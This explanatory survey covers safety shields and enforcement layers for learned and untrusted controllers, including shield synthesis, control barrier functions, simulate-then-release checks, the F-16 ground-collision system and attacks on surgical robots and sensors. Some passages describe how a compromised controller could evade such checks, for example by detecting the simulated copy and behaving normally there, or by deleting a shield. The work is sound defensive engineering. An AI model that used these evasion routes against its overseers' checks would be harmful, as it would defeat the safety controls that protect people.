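Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, proposed shields for chip designs too complicated to verify. Their example is a set of traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The controller may use car sensors, pedestrian buttons and even the weather, but only three rules matter for safety:

- The two roads never have green lights at the same time.
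- Both lights are red when an emergency vehicle is approaching.
- The green light never passes from one road to the other without both being red in between.

A few logic gates can enforce the first two rules. The highway gets a green light if the controller requests one and no emergency vehicle is coming. The farm road gets one under the same conditions, but stays red if the controller also requests green for the highway.

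The third rule requires memory and sometimes a guess. Suppose the farm road has a green light and the controller outputs green for both roads. The shield can keep the farm road green or turn both lights red, but it cannot determine which output the controller should have produced. If it assumes the wrong one, it may treat the controller's next output as another mistake and correct it needlessly. Bloem and colleagues' shield tracks both possibilities until a later output rules one out.

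One shield design may depart from the controller's outputs for at most a fixed number of steps after a mistake. If the controller makes a second mistake in that time, the shield stops trying to minimise its changes but still enforces the rules. An intruder therefore cannot get around the rules by causing repeated mistakes.

Engineers need to certify only the shield, or the program that generates it, because the guarantee doesn't depend on how the traffic controller works.

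### Safety as a game

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied shields to controllers that learn by trial and error. The method turns a safety rule and a simplified model of the plant into a two-player game. One player chooses commands, and the other, the plant, makes any move the model allows. The first player loses if the plant ever breaks the rule. The recoverable set is therefore the first player's winning region, the states from which it can keep the plant within the rule whatever moves the plant makes.

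Suppose a robot is driving straight at a wall on a floor divided into cells. Its speed is 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per turn. Each turn, the controller changes the speed by at most 1, and the robot then moves at the new speed. The floor may be wet, so a moving robot may slide one cell further. The robot crashes if it moves more cells than there are between it and the wall.

A program finds the winning region by working backwards from the crashes. At speed 3 with a gap of 2, the best command is to slow to speed 2, but if it slides, the robot still covers 3 cells and crashes. The program marks this state as lost. It then marks any state from which every command may lead to a crash or to a state already marked. At speed 3 with a gap of 4, the robot can slow down and survive the turn, but a slide would leave it at speed 2 with a gap of 1. That state is already marked, because the robot could slow to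 speed 1 and still slide into the wall, so the program marks the state with a gap of 4 too. It stops when a pass finds no more states to mark.

The result is a table of permitted commands:

| Gap (cells) | Stopped | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | same | slower | lost | lost |
| 2–4 | same, faster | slower, same | slower | lost |
| 5–8 | same, faster | any | slower, same | slower |
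| 9 or more | same, faster | any | any | slower, same |

While the robot is running, the shield only has to look up the robot's gap and speed. If the controller commands "faster" at speed 2, the shield changes the command to "same" when the gap is 6 and to "slower" when the gap is 4.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields block a command only when it could lead to a violation in some plant that fits the model. But a real plant may be less dangerous than the model. On a floor that is always dry, the robot in the example could safely move at speed 3 from a gap of 6, whereas the table requires a gap of 9.

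The shield can also go before the learning controller and give it a list of permitted commands to choose from. This works well in training, but a compromised controller can ignore the list, so only a shield placed after the controller can enforce safety limits.

That shield has to stay in place after training, because the controller may still choose unsafe commands. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that this can happen whether the designer penalises the controller for each command the shield replaces or gives it the reward that the replacement earned.

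### Shields that accept some risk

Sometimes no state is safe in the worst case. For example, if the model allows the brakes to fail at any moment, a moving robot is always at risk of an accident. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes probabilistic shields for such cases. These permit a command if the chance of an accident within a set number of steps is low enough, assuming that the controller acts as safely as possible afterwards.

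In one simulation, a delivery drone had a 5 per cent chance of being blown off course in each cell of a grid. A shield that allowed no risk made the drone fly around a building. With a risk limit of 3 per cent, the drone could take a shorter route between the buildings.

Koenighofer and colleagues acknowledge that the controller can take a permitted risk again at every step, so the total risk may exceed the limit. If each risky command has an independent 3 per cent chance of causing an accident, an attacker who sends 20 of them has about a 46 per cent chance of causing at least one. Probabilistic shields therefore suit random faults better than compromised controllers. They also need realistic probabilities, which engineers may not have. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a learned model for the shield.

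### Control barrier functions

Real gaps and speeds vary continuously, so a table can only approximate them. A control barrier function is a quantity *h* that is positive inside the permitted set and zero at its edge. The shield limits how fast *h* may fall:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

The designer chooses the positive number *α*. The smaller *h* gets, the more slowly the shield lets it fall. If the condition always holds, *h* multiplied by e^(*αt*) never decreases. So *h* at time *t* is at least its starting value multiplied by e^(−*αt*), which is never negative. With *α* = 2 per second, *h* takes at least 0.35 seconds to halve.

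For a robot approaching a wall, let *d* be the gap, *v* the speed, *b* the maximum braking and *u* the commanded acceleration towards the wall. The robot needs *v*²/(2*b*) to stop, so a natural choice is

*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*).

The gap shrinks at the rate *v*, and the stopping distance grows at the rate *vu*/*b*. Therefore d*h*/d*t* = −*v* − *vu*/*b*, and the condition becomes

*u* ≤ *b*(*αh*/*v* − 1).

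The table shows the highest acceleration that the shield allows, in m/s², when *v* is 1 m/s and *b* is 5 m/s².

| Gap (m) | *h* (m) | *α* = 1 | *α* = 2 | *α* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.5 | +4 | +40 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | −4 | −3 | +5 |
| 0.1 | 0 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

With *α* = 2, the shield passes a command of +2 m/s² unchanged at 1 metre but replaces it with −3 m/s² at 0.3 metres. With *α* = 1, the shield already brakes at 1 metre. With *α* = 10, it still passes the command at 0.3 metres, which leaves less room for delays and errors.

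At *h* = 0, the shield commands full braking whatever the value of *α*. The robot can carry out this command because *b* is defined as the braking it can deliver. But if the engineers measured *b* with the robot empty and it now carries a heavy load, the shield will command more braking than the robot can provide.

The proof also assumes that the shield corrects the command continuously. Suppose an arm is 1 centimetre from a person and moving towards them at 1 centimetre per second. With *α* = 2, the formula allows an acceleration of almost 5 m/s² because the arm is moving so slowly. If the shield doesn't act again for 0.1 seconds, the arm can travel 2.6 centimetres, enough to hit the person. The designer has to subtract the distance the arm could cover between corrections, as in the section on safety invariants.

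An arm's command contains several numbers, and each obstacle adds a limit. The shield looks for the command that satisfies all the limits with the smallest squared difference from the original. This is a quadratic program, which standard solvers handle in milliseconds if it is small.

### Computing the largest recoverable set

Finding *h* for the wall was easy because the stopping distance has a simple formula. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is a general method for computing such a function. It starts from a margin *l*(*x*), such as the gap, that is negative when the plant breaks the safety invariant. It then calculates *V*(*x*), the smallest margin the plant will ever reach from state *x* if the safety layer always makes the best choice and outside disturbances are always as bad as possible. The recoverable set consists of the states where *V* is at least zero.

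A program starts with *V* = *l* and repeatedly updates every state:

*V*_new(*x*) = min{ *l*(*x*), max_*u* min_*w* *V*_old(*x*′) }

Here *x*′ is the state a moment later, after command *u* and disturbance *w*. The new value is the smaller of the current margin and the best worst-case margin later. This method is much like the program for the robot on the wet floor, but it also calculates how much margin remains instead of only marking states as lost. As the time step shrinks, the update becomes the Hamilton–Jacobi differential equation.

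For a robot moving towards a wall, *V* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*), which is the same as the *h* above, so that shield protects the largest possible recoverable set. For a more complicated machine, a hand-designed *h* usually protects less than the largest possible set.

The memory and computing time needed grow quickly with the number of variables, because the program stores and updates a number for every combination of their values. With 100 values per variable, two variables give 10,000 combinations and six give a trillion. A six-joint arm has 12 variables, which give 10²⁴ combinations. At a billion updates per second, a single pass would take about 32 million years.

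Shields based on games have the same problem. Koenighofer and colleagues report that current methods handle billions of states, enough for only four or five variables with 100 values each. Designers can leave out variables that don't affect safety, such as a drone's destination. They can also approximate *V* with a neural network, as Derajić does, or simulate each command as it arrives, as the next section describes.

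### A shield for a learned robot arm

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) adds a shield to one such model, π0.5, without retraining it. The robot arm has to complete a task, such as putting a sugar cube in a cup, without disturbing another object nearby.

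Before the arm moves, a vision-language model names the object to avoid and a second model finds it in the images. The software fits an ellipsoid around the object using a depth camera. Five more ellipsoids cover the arm's gripper, wrist and forearm. About 20 times a second, the shield solves a quadratic program to keep all five clear of the object. Meanwhile, it follows the object by tracking points in the camera image.

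Agarwal tested the shield in simulation, with the object stationary or moving in one of five ways. The averages were:

| Share of runs | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Arm disturbed the object | 65.6% | 27.3% |
| Arm completed the task | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| Arm completed the task without disturbing the object | 29.4% | 50.4% |

A disturbance here means moving the object by more than 1 millimetre. The rate of contact between robot and object fell from 53.9 to 13.2 per cent. A small real arm touched the object in 11 of 16 runs without the shield and 3 of 16 with it. It completed the task in 13 runs without the shield and 11 with it.

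Better cameras would prevent only some of the remaining disturbances. In the test where the object moved 30 centimetres away, the arm disturbed it in 22.4 per cent of runs, and still did so in 18.4 per cent when the shield received the object's exact shape and motion. One possible reason is that the elbow and upper arm have no ellipsoids. The shield also uses the command to the hand to predict how the forearm will move, although the joints can produce the same hand movement in different ways.

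The shield added little computing time. Each check took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop processor, while each call to the learned model took 177. One call produces ten commands, so the shield needs about 20 milliseconds to check them all.

### A drone with a learned safety layer

Aero-VPA (Lee, 2026) is a learned controller that flies a simulated drone through forests. Its first safety layer, also learned, slows or stops the drone when five neural predictions of what comes next disagree too much. With only this layer, the drone crashed in 27 of 36 flights that Lee recorded in detail. The layer's emergency stop was not active in the last second before any of those crashes.

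Lee then added a shield with no learned parts. It keeps obstacles in memory for 15 seconds because the drone's camera covers only 73 degrees. It also limits the drone's speed towards the nearest stored points within 3.5 metres. At *h* metres outside a 0.55-metre safety radius, the limit is the lower of 1.5*h* and √(6*h*) metres per second. √(6*h*) is the speed from which the drone can stop within *h* metres by braking at 3 m/s². The limit is 1.5 metres per second when *h* is 1 metre and 3 metres per second when *h* is 2 metres.

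The version of the controller that performed best without the shield completed 21.1 per cent of 180 flights. With the shield, it completed 52.2 per cent, and its crash rate fell from 72.2 to 22.2 per cent. Five other versions improved by similar amounts.

Lee proves that the drone can't enter the safety radius around a stationary point if it follows every velocity command exactly and the limit holds throughout. The simulated drone doesn't follow commands exactly, because it responds after 0.24 seconds and then changes speed gradually. At 1.5 metres per second, it travels about another 1.1 metres after a command to stop. To compensate, the shield checks the drone's predicted position 0.4 seconds ahead, which is only 0.6 metres away at that speed. Lee states that the shield carries no safety guarantee.

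The first version of the shield could take over and back the drone away from an obstacle, then steer it towards its destination. In a trial of 36 flights, the drone crashed 11 times, and the shield was flying it in 10 of those crashes. Eight of those 10 crashes were into obstacles beside or behind the camera. Lee then made the shield back away more slowly and applied the shield's own speed limits to these movements. With the revised shield, the drone crashed nine times on the same flights, including seven times while the shield was in control. Engineers have to examine a shield that can fly the drone as carefully as any other fallback controller.

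### Freezing

A shield that makes the smallest possible correction can leave a robot stuck. Suppose a drone reaches the edge of the safety radius around a tree while its controller commands 1 metre per second straight at the trunk. The shield removes the movement towards the tree, so the drone stops. If the command pointed 30 degrees to one side of the trunk, half a metre per second of sideways movement would remain and the drone could slide past.

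When a shield changes its command, a planner would choose another route, but a learned controller may repeat the same command indefinitely. In Lee's tests, the shield raised the share of flights that ran out of time from 2.8 to 23.3 per cent. In Agarwal's tests with stationary objects, the share of runs in which the arm avoided the object but didn't finish its task likewise rose from 1.5 to 21.9 per cent.

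The controller may receive no information about the shield's corrections. π0.5 plans ten commands at a time, so it can't react when the shield changes the first few. Agarwal suggests feeding the corrections back to the model. In Lee's drone design, the controller receives the corrected command as a record of its last action. If the drone still makes less than 0.3 metres of progress in 5 seconds, the shield turns it towards its destination and moves it forward for one second.

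Too much caution has the same effect. Lee's first shield also limited the drone's speed to 1 metre per second when the neural predictions disagreed. This limit was active for an average of 18 seconds per flight and made some flights run out of time, so Lee switched it off.

A drone that freezes in the air is also using up its battery, so it still needs a landing fallback like the SOTER drone's.

### When the limits conflict

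Two limits may conflict and leave no permitted command. For example, a driverless vehicle might have to brake at 3 m/s² or more to avoid a person in front, but at no more than 2 m/s² to avoid being hit by the lorry behind. A quadratic program with both limits as constraints then has no solution.

When its limits conflict, Agarwal's shield carries out the original command unchanged and records that it did so. This may be acceptable in an experiment where nobody is trying to defeat the shield, but an intruder could use it to get around the shield. They would only have to steer the arm into a position where the limits conflict, and the shield would then carry out whatever command they sent next.

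Lee's shield corrects a drone's command for one obstacle at a time and goes through all the obstacles twice. A correction for one tree may push the drone towards another, so the final command can still break a limit.

When limits conflict, designers can relax the least important one or hand over to a fallback controller. Calculating the recoverable set for all the limits together is better because it prevents the conflict, as in the railway-crossing example. Alshiekh and colleagues do this for a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 2 litres a second flow in when the valve is open, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds.

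Two separate shields could conflict here. If the valve opened at 98 litres, the tank could be full a second later, but the valve would have to stay open for two more seconds. The combined shield doesn't let the valve open above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres. When the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because closing it for three seconds can drain 3 litres. The same method could resolve the conflict between the two valve rules in the section on guards.

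The combined game for this tank has 602 states. Connecting three such tanks could raise that to about 218 million, so designers may be able to combine only the limits that are likely to conflict.

### Moving a shield to separate hardware

An intruder who took over the controller's computer could delete either Agarwal's shield or Lee's, so the second premise from the opening section fails for both. Agarwal runs the learned model and the shield on different parts of the same laptop chip. Lee runs them in the same program, where a slow decision by the controller also delays the shield's commands.

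A shield on its own chip would need sole access to the motors, as in TAIGA's two-board robot. It would also need its own connections to the sensors. Otherwise, a compromised controller could report that the glass on the table was a metre further away than it really was.

The table for the robot on the wet floor would be easy to move onto the chip. It covers ten gaps and four speeds, with one bit for each of three commands, so it fits in 120 bits. The formula for the wall needs only a few arithmetic operations. A quadratic program is harder, because solvers usually repeat a calculation until the answer is accurate enough. The designer would have to fix the number of repetitions and make the chip apply the brakes if the answer still broke a limit. The chip should also check the commands to the individual joints, which determine how the whole arm moves.

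Agarwal's method of identifying the object would be the hardest part to move into a separate shield. It relies on large learned models that wouldn't fit on a small chip and nobody can prove correct. One of them also takes the task instruction as input, and an attacker may be able to write that instruction. A separate shield could instead use a depth sensor and fixed distances to keep the arm away from everything outside a marked work area. It would need no language model, but it couldn't protect a glass inside the work area.

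A robot can have both kinds of shield. The shield on the main computer would protect particular objects from the learned controller's mistakes. The simpler shield on the separate chip would still limit speed and distance if an intruder deleted the first one.

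## Simulating a command before it is carried out

A shield needs the set of states the machine can recover from, and for a six-joint arm nobody can compute that whole set in advance. But at any moment the arm is in only one state and its controller proposes only one command, so the enforcement layer can run a quick simulation to check whether that command would leave the arm able to stop.

Engineers also use simulation at design time, to tune a controller or test an enforcement layer. Those simulations can run overnight, and an engineer studies the results before the machine moves. A simulation used to approve or block commands has to finish within milliseconds, and nobody reviews the result, so the machine will carry out an unsafe command if the simulation wrongly classifies it as safe.

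### Simulate, then release

The layer holds each command back while it goes through four steps:

1. Copy the latest measurements of the plant into a model.
2. Apply the proposed command to the model for one control cycle.
3. From the resulting state, simulate the backup action, such as full braking, until the model reaches a safe state.
4. Release the command if the whole simulated path keeps to the safety invariant. Otherwise, carry out the backup action.

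The third step keeps the plant in the recoverable set. Suppose the moving axis from the section on safety invariants is 25 centimetres from a wall and approaching it at 1 m/s, and the controller accelerates it at 2 m/s². After 0.2 seconds the axis is one centimetre from the wall and can no longer stop in time, but a simulation that ended there would show no collision.

With a control cycle of 0.1 seconds and brakes that slow the axis at 5 m/s², the full check rejects the first such command because the axis would need 25.4 centimetres to stop.

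When the layer rejects a command, the backup action still works, because the layer released the previous command only after checking that the backup action would work afterward. This is the induction argument from the opening section. The permitted set *P* consists of the states from which the backup action succeeds. Nobody has to calculate *P*, because each simulation only tests whether the state the command would lead to is in it.

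The drone framework SOTER accounts for every command that the controller might send before the next check. Simulating only the command about to be carried out lets the machine work closer to its limits, but requires that nothing alter the command between the check and the actuator.

### Replacing a rejected command

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes two established methods of this kind. Osbert Bastani's model predictive shielding switches to a backup controller whenever it can't certify that the plant would be recoverable after the learned controller's command. Kim Wabersich and Melanie Zeilinger's predictive safety filter instead solves an optimisation problem for each command.

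The filter looks for a sequence of commands that keeps the plant within its limits and ends in a state known to be safe. Of these, it chooses one whose first command is as close as possible to the controller's. In the example above, model predictive shielding would brake at 5 m/s², while the filter would only reduce the acceleration from 2 to about 1.86 m/s², since the axis could then just stop in time. If the filter finds no suitable sequence at the next cycle, it can continue with the one it found before.

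The filter can also find escapes that a fixed backup action misses. A vehicle that is too close to an obstacle to stop in time may still have room to steer around it, and a layer that simulates only braking would have intervened earlier. But the filter's optimiser may need many attempts and can run out of time, while simulating one braking manoeuvre takes a predictable number of calculations, so the fixed backup is probably the better choice on a small safety chip.

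### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The US Air Force has used this principle on F-16 fighters since 2014, with the pilot in place of the untrusted controller. The automatic ground-collision avoidance system repeatedly simulates a recovery manoeuvre, in which the aircraft rolls upright and pulls up at about 5 *g*. It compares the simulated path with a stored terrain map. When the path is about to touch a safety margin above the ground, the system takes over and flies the manoeuvre, then returns control to the pilot.

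A fixed minimum height would work much less well. An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second loses about 125 metres of height during a one-second roll and roughly another 210 during the pull-up. The same recovery from a 60-degree dive takes about 1,000 metres. A limit high enough for the steeper dive would prevent pilots from flying low, which is part of their job.

The designers considered it more important to avoid needless interventions than to prevent every collision, because pilots switch off a system that keeps interrupting them. In 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a steep dive, and the system pulled the aircraft out. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

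This record is the best practical evidence for simulating a backup action during operation, though the system works under favourable conditions. The terrain is fixed, and engineers can predict how an F-16 will respond to its controls far better than how a robot's gripper will hold an unfamiliar object. The system also protects against disoriented or unconscious pilots but not against malicious software in the flight computer, because that computer has to carry out the pull-up.

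### Running the controller ahead of time

Simulating a single command can't reveal what the controller will do later. Lerner's dissertation describes TECEP (Trust Enhancement of Critical Embedded Processes), a forerunner of his TAIGA guard that is meant to predict this later behavior. It runs a copy of the controller faster than real time, so that dormant malicious code shows its effect early. Franklin's *Using High-level Synthesis to Predict and Preempt Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2014) describes the same system more fully.

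The real controller runs on a chip's main processor. A smaller processor, built from the chip's FPGA circuits, runs an identical copy of the control program connected to a model of the plant. Separate circuits hold the backup controller and a monitor that decides which controller drives the plant. Once every millisecond, the copy goes through this routine:

1. Run for one cycle, to keep in step with the real controller.
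2. Save the current state of the program and the model.
3. Run for another 200 cycles as fast as possible, and report the state that the plant would then be in.
4. Restore the saved state and wait for the next millisecond.

The monitor passes the real controller's command only if the measured state, the state in the monitor's own model and the predicted state are all within limits. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over.

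#### The motor experiment

Lerner and Franklin tested TECEP on a motor whose speed had to stay between −3.2 and 3.2 in arbitrary units. They planted code in the controller that did nothing for 350 milliseconds and then drove the motor to its maximum speed.

| Protection | When the backup took over | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 3.33 |
| Monitor without prediction | 480 ms | About 3.2 |
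| Monitor with prediction | 280 ms | Well within the limit |

Without prediction, the monitor reacted only when the motor's speed reached the limit, 130 milliseconds after the attack began. Lerner says the speed was approaching the limit at that point, while Franklin says it had exceeded it. Franklin's version fits the design better, since a monitor without prediction acts only once a reading is out of range.

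With prediction, the backup took control 70 milliseconds before the malicious code started, because the copy, running 200 milliseconds ahead, had already reached the moment when the motor would exceed its limit. In another run, the malicious code stopped at 650 milliseconds. The copy also predicted this, and according to Franklin, the real controller regained control at 655 milliseconds.

The experiment shows that the mechanism works, but under very easy conditions. The motor was simulated, so the prediction didn't have to account for wear or a changing load. The malicious code also activated after a fixed number of cycles, which a faster copy will always reach first.

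Code that waits for a message from the network is harder to predict, because the copy can't receive a message before somebody sends it. If the copy received the message at the same time as the real controller, it could predict the result almost at once, about 130 milliseconds before the motor reached its limit. But Lerner and his colleagues hadn't yet built the link that would forward supervisory commands to the copy, so only the monitor's check on the measured speed would respond. Lerner accepts that designers may leave prediction out where the plant depends on events outside the model.

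The copy also reports only the state at the end of its 200 cycles, so the prediction could miss a burst of speed that follows a new message and ends within 200 milliseconds.

#### Screening new software

An earlier design in Lerner's dissertation uses the copy to test updates to the control program. The copy runs the new version from the plant's current state, and the real controller receives the update only if the simulation predicts no violation. The copy then keeps running ahead of the real controller, because the update may contain code that stays dormant during the initial test.

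How far ahead the copy can simulate depends on its speed and on how often it synchronises with the plant's measured state. A copy that runs ten times faster than the plant and synchronises every 10 seconds can simulate up to 100 seconds ahead. Synchronising less often extends this range, but also gives the model longer to drift from the real plant. Lerner gives the equations for an aircraft's pitch control as an example of this design, but no test results.

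### Code that behaves well in the simulation

Malicious code may detect that it is running in the copy of the controller and behave normally there. It could recognize the copy because the sensor readings come from a model and a simulated millisecond takes 1.43 microseconds. Franklin also warns that an attacker who compromised the software supervising the copy could make it report every future state as safe.

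In both cases TECEP would lose its early warning but keep its basic protection. The copy is untrusted, so its reports can trigger a switch to the backup controller but can't cancel an alarm based on the measured speed. Under attack, TECEP would perform as it did in the experiment without prediction, in which the backup took over at 480 milliseconds.

Simulate-then-release doesn't have this weakness, because the controller's program never runs inside the simulation. The layer holds the actual command and simulates carrying it out, followed by a backup action that the attacker can't change. The layer tests the same command it would release, regardless of how the malicious code chose it. A plant could use a copy of the controller for early warning and rely on simulate-then-release for the guarantee.

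### Surgical robots

*Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots* (Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues, 2016) showed why the layer must release exactly the command it checked. The study used the Raven II, a two-armed research robot that a surgeon controls from a console. The robot's software compares each motor command with fixed limits before sending it to the circuits that drive the motors. If a command is unsafe, the software stops sending a regular "I'm alive" signal to a PLC, which then puts the robot into an emergency stop.

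The researchers altered motor commands after this check, and the robot's existing safety mechanisms didn't prevent the harm. The attacks could make the arms jump a few millimetres within a few milliseconds, or force a halt in the middle of an operation.

Alemzadeh and colleagues use a model of the motors and joints to estimate what each command would do before the robot carries it out. Their method predicts the robot's next state and raises an alarm if the change in a single step is too large, according to *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (Zhang, Afroze and colleagues, 2026). In experiments on the robot, the method detected and mitigated malicious commands with an average accuracy of 90 per cent.

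That is a useful improvement on fixed limits, but probably not enough for an operating theatre. Accuracy reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, and even a low rate of false alarms can add up. Zhang and colleagues' own detector checks a stretch of movement every 227 milliseconds, or about 15,850 times an hour. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 100 harmless stretches, it would raise about 160 false alarms an hour, and stopping a surgical robot in response is not always safe.

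A limit on the change in one step also allows slow movements. Zhang and colleagues added simulated tampering to recordings from a real Raven II and tested their learned detector on them. The smallest sudden offset it could detect in a joint was 0.019 degrees. A gradual offset had to reach 0.174 degrees within 227 milliseconds, so the detector missed any drift slower than about 0.77 degrees per second. A joint drifting at half a degree per second would be 5 degrees out of place after ten seconds.

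A layer that simulated the arm's path would stop even a slow drift before the arm crossed a fixed boundary. But a model of motors and joints doesn't include the patient's tissue, and the boundary would have to move with the patient's breathing.

### How errors grow

Every model is slightly wrong, and the error usually grows along the simulated path. Suppose each step of a simulation adds 1 millimetre of error, and the error already there grows by 5 per cent per step. The error is 1 millimetre after one step, 2.05 after two and 3.15 after three. After *n* steps it is

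*e*ₙ = (1.05ⁿ − 1) / 0.05 millimetres.

To be sure that a simulated path is safe, the layer must keep it at least this far from every obstacle.

| Steps | Margin if errors only add up | Margin with 5% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 mm | 33 mm |
| 50 | 50 mm | 209 mm |
| 100 | 100 mm | 2,610 mm |

With 20 steps, an arm can still work fairly close to people and objects, but with 100, the required margin is longer than most arms. Measuring more often keeps errors from carrying over from one check to the next, but each check still needs a margin for its own path.

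The simulation has to run until the backup action is complete, so the designer can't shorten it at will. The axis in the earlier example needs 0.1 seconds for the command and 0.24 seconds for braking. At 10 milliseconds per step, the simulation takes 34 steps and would require a margin of 85 millimetres on top of the 25 centimetres needed to stop. Stronger brakes would shorten both the stopping distance and the simulation.

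In some plants, existing errors shrink with each step. If they shrink by a tenth each time, as deviations did in the simplest model in the section on actuators, the total error never exceeds 10 millimetres, however long the simulation runs. A backup controller that corrects itself from sensor readings can also make errors shrink, if the readings are accurate.

### Time, friction and contact

The plant keeps moving while the layer simulates, so the simulation should start from where the plant will be when the command takes effect. If the simulation hasn't finished by then, the layer has to treat the command as unsafe.

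TECEP's motor model is simple enough to simulate 200 cycles in about 0.29 milliseconds, well within the 1 millisecond available, and Franklin estimates that the processor could manage 500. If the prediction takes longer than 0.75 milliseconds, the backup controller takes over until somebody resets the system. A detailed simulation of a robot is much harder to finish in time. If the backup action lasts 2 seconds and the simulator works in 1-millisecond steps, it must compute 2,000 steps. To finish within 10 milliseconds, it can spend only 5 microseconds on each. Designers may have to use a cruder model and a larger safety margin.

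Whether a backup action is safe can depend on friction. Suppose a robot carries a box on a flat tray and its backup is to brake at 5 m/s². With a friction coefficient of 0.6, the box stays in place when braking at up to 5.9 m/s². If the tray is damp and the coefficient falls to 0.4, the box starts to slide at 3.9 m/s², so the backup throws it off. A simulator that assumes a dry tray would still approve commands that rely on this backup.

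Contact is hard to simulate because small errors in position become large errors in force. If an arm presses on a surface with a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre, an error of 1 millimetre changes the predicted force by 100 newtons. The same error hardly matters when the arm is moving through empty space. For tasks that involve contact, a slip clutch or a force limit in the motor is therefore a better final safeguard than a check based on simulated force.

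### Learned world models as simulators

A learned world model is trained on examples to predict the consequences of actions, so it can cover things that engineers find hard to write down, such as whether a gripper is about to get stuck. Zhong and colleagues at a Chinese robotics company use a type of world model called a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). It predicts a compact numerical description of the future scene, which takes much less computing than generating a video of it.

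For each decision, another part of the software proposes 16 short movements. The JEPA model predicts 2 seconds ahead and estimates how much progress each movement would make and how likely it is to end in a collision or failure. These estimates only determine how the movements are ranked. A separate shield, with no learned parts, tests each movement against limits such as joint range, speed and distance from obstacles. It also checks that the robot could still brake safely afterwards, which is the third step of the algorithm at the start of this section. The robot carries out the highest-ranked movement that passes. If none passes, it stops, and it may then back up, look for other movements or call a person.

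Zhong and colleagues ran 600 simulated episodes with each version:

| Version | Completed the task | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Original controller | 54% | 18% |
| With a one-step collision check | 53% | 11% |
| With the full shield | 55% | 4% |
| With the learned ranking only | 59% | 9% |
| With the ranking and the full shield | 62% | 3% |

Nearly all the improvement in safety comes from the shield. When the learned ranking was added to it, collisions fell from about 24 to about 18 in 600 episodes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The ranking also helped the robot finish more tasks. The full shield did much better than the check that looked only one step ahead, but it contains several other tests besides braking, so the braking check may explain only part of that difference.

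Zhong and colleagues considered building safety into the ranking, with a large penalty for likely collisions. They rejected this because a penalty discourages dangerous movements without ruling them out, and a model that is confident and wrong can still rank one first, however large the penalty. With a separate shield, the limits stay the same when engineers retrain the model or when its answer arrives late. On the robot's computer, a full decision takes about 590 milliseconds, while the shield takes 14.

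Zhong and colleagues report that the learned model missed 14 per cent of collisions, using an alarm threshold chosen to catch 90 per cent of collisions in separate data. That figure may be unreliable, because they also report that random guessing missed 88 per cent. With a threshold chosen in the same way, random guessing should miss only about 10 per cent.

Even if the 14 per cent figure is right, it is far too high for a model that has to stop an attacker. If a compromised controller proposes 16 movements that would all end in a collision, and the model has an independent 14 per cent chance of missing each one, the chance that it misses at least one is about 91 per cent. In practice the misses may not be independent, because the model may make similar mistakes about similar movements, but an attacker can search for the kind of movement it gets wrong.

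Zhong and colleagues guarantee only that every movement the robot carries out has passed the shield's tests. An accident can still happen if the depth sensor can't detect a glass door or a load lengthens the stopping distance. They keep the shield on the robot so that a network failure can't disable it, but they don't describe separate hardware for it. An intruder might therefore be able to delete it, like the shields in the previous section.

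## When the sensor readings are false

A layer that simulates commands begins by copying the latest measurements into its model. If the measurements are wrong, the simulation starts from the wrong state, and the layer may approve a command that causes a collision. Guards, shields and fallback controllers also use measurements to decide when to act. All of these mechanisms rely on the third premise from the opening section, that measurements are accurate within a stated error.

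The level switch in the opening section's tank trips at 187 centimetres, which allows for a reading up to 3 centimetres low. If the reading is 20 centimetres low, it shows only 180 when the water reaches the rim at 200. The switch never trips, even though it works and its setting was calculated correctly.

The moving axis from the section on safety invariants needs 25 centimetres to stop. If its sensor overestimates the distance to a person by 10 centimetres, the layer reacts when the person is only 15 centimetres away, and the axis hits them at about 1 metre per second.

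If the designer knows how large the errors can be, the designer can compensate with a larger margin. An error in distance adds directly to the margin, so this axis needs 35 centimetres. An error in speed also lengthens the stopping distance. If the speed reading may be 0.1 metres per second too low, the axis needs another 4 centimetres.

The accuracy figure on a sensor's data sheet covers effects such as noise and temperature, but not an attacker who can produce any reading the sensor can give. No useful margin on the trip setting protects against such an attacker, because if a nearly full tank can read empty, no setting above zero is safe.

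### Where false readings come from

A compromised controller may pass false readings to the enforcement layer. Wiring the sensor directly to the layer prevents this, as Lanotte and colleagues do with their PLC enforcers. The controller must also be unable to change the sensor's calibration, or it could still falsify the readings.

Neither direct wiring nor encryption helps if someone makes the sensor itself produce false readings, because the signal is already false when it leaves the sensor. *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2018) lists research in which people caused false readings in satellite-navigation receivers, gyroscopes, accelerometers, the optical sensors that drones use to track their movement over the ground, and the wheel-speed sensors of a car's anti-lock brakes. In the paper's own example, a drone with false gyroscope readings left its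 route and crashed.

Perception software can also misinterpret an accurate picture, for instance by mistaking a person in dark clothes for a shadow. *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (2022) derives conditions under which an attacker can use false perception and sensor data to push a machine out of its safe region while remaining hard to detect. In its lane-keeping example, the attack could push a car to either side of the road.

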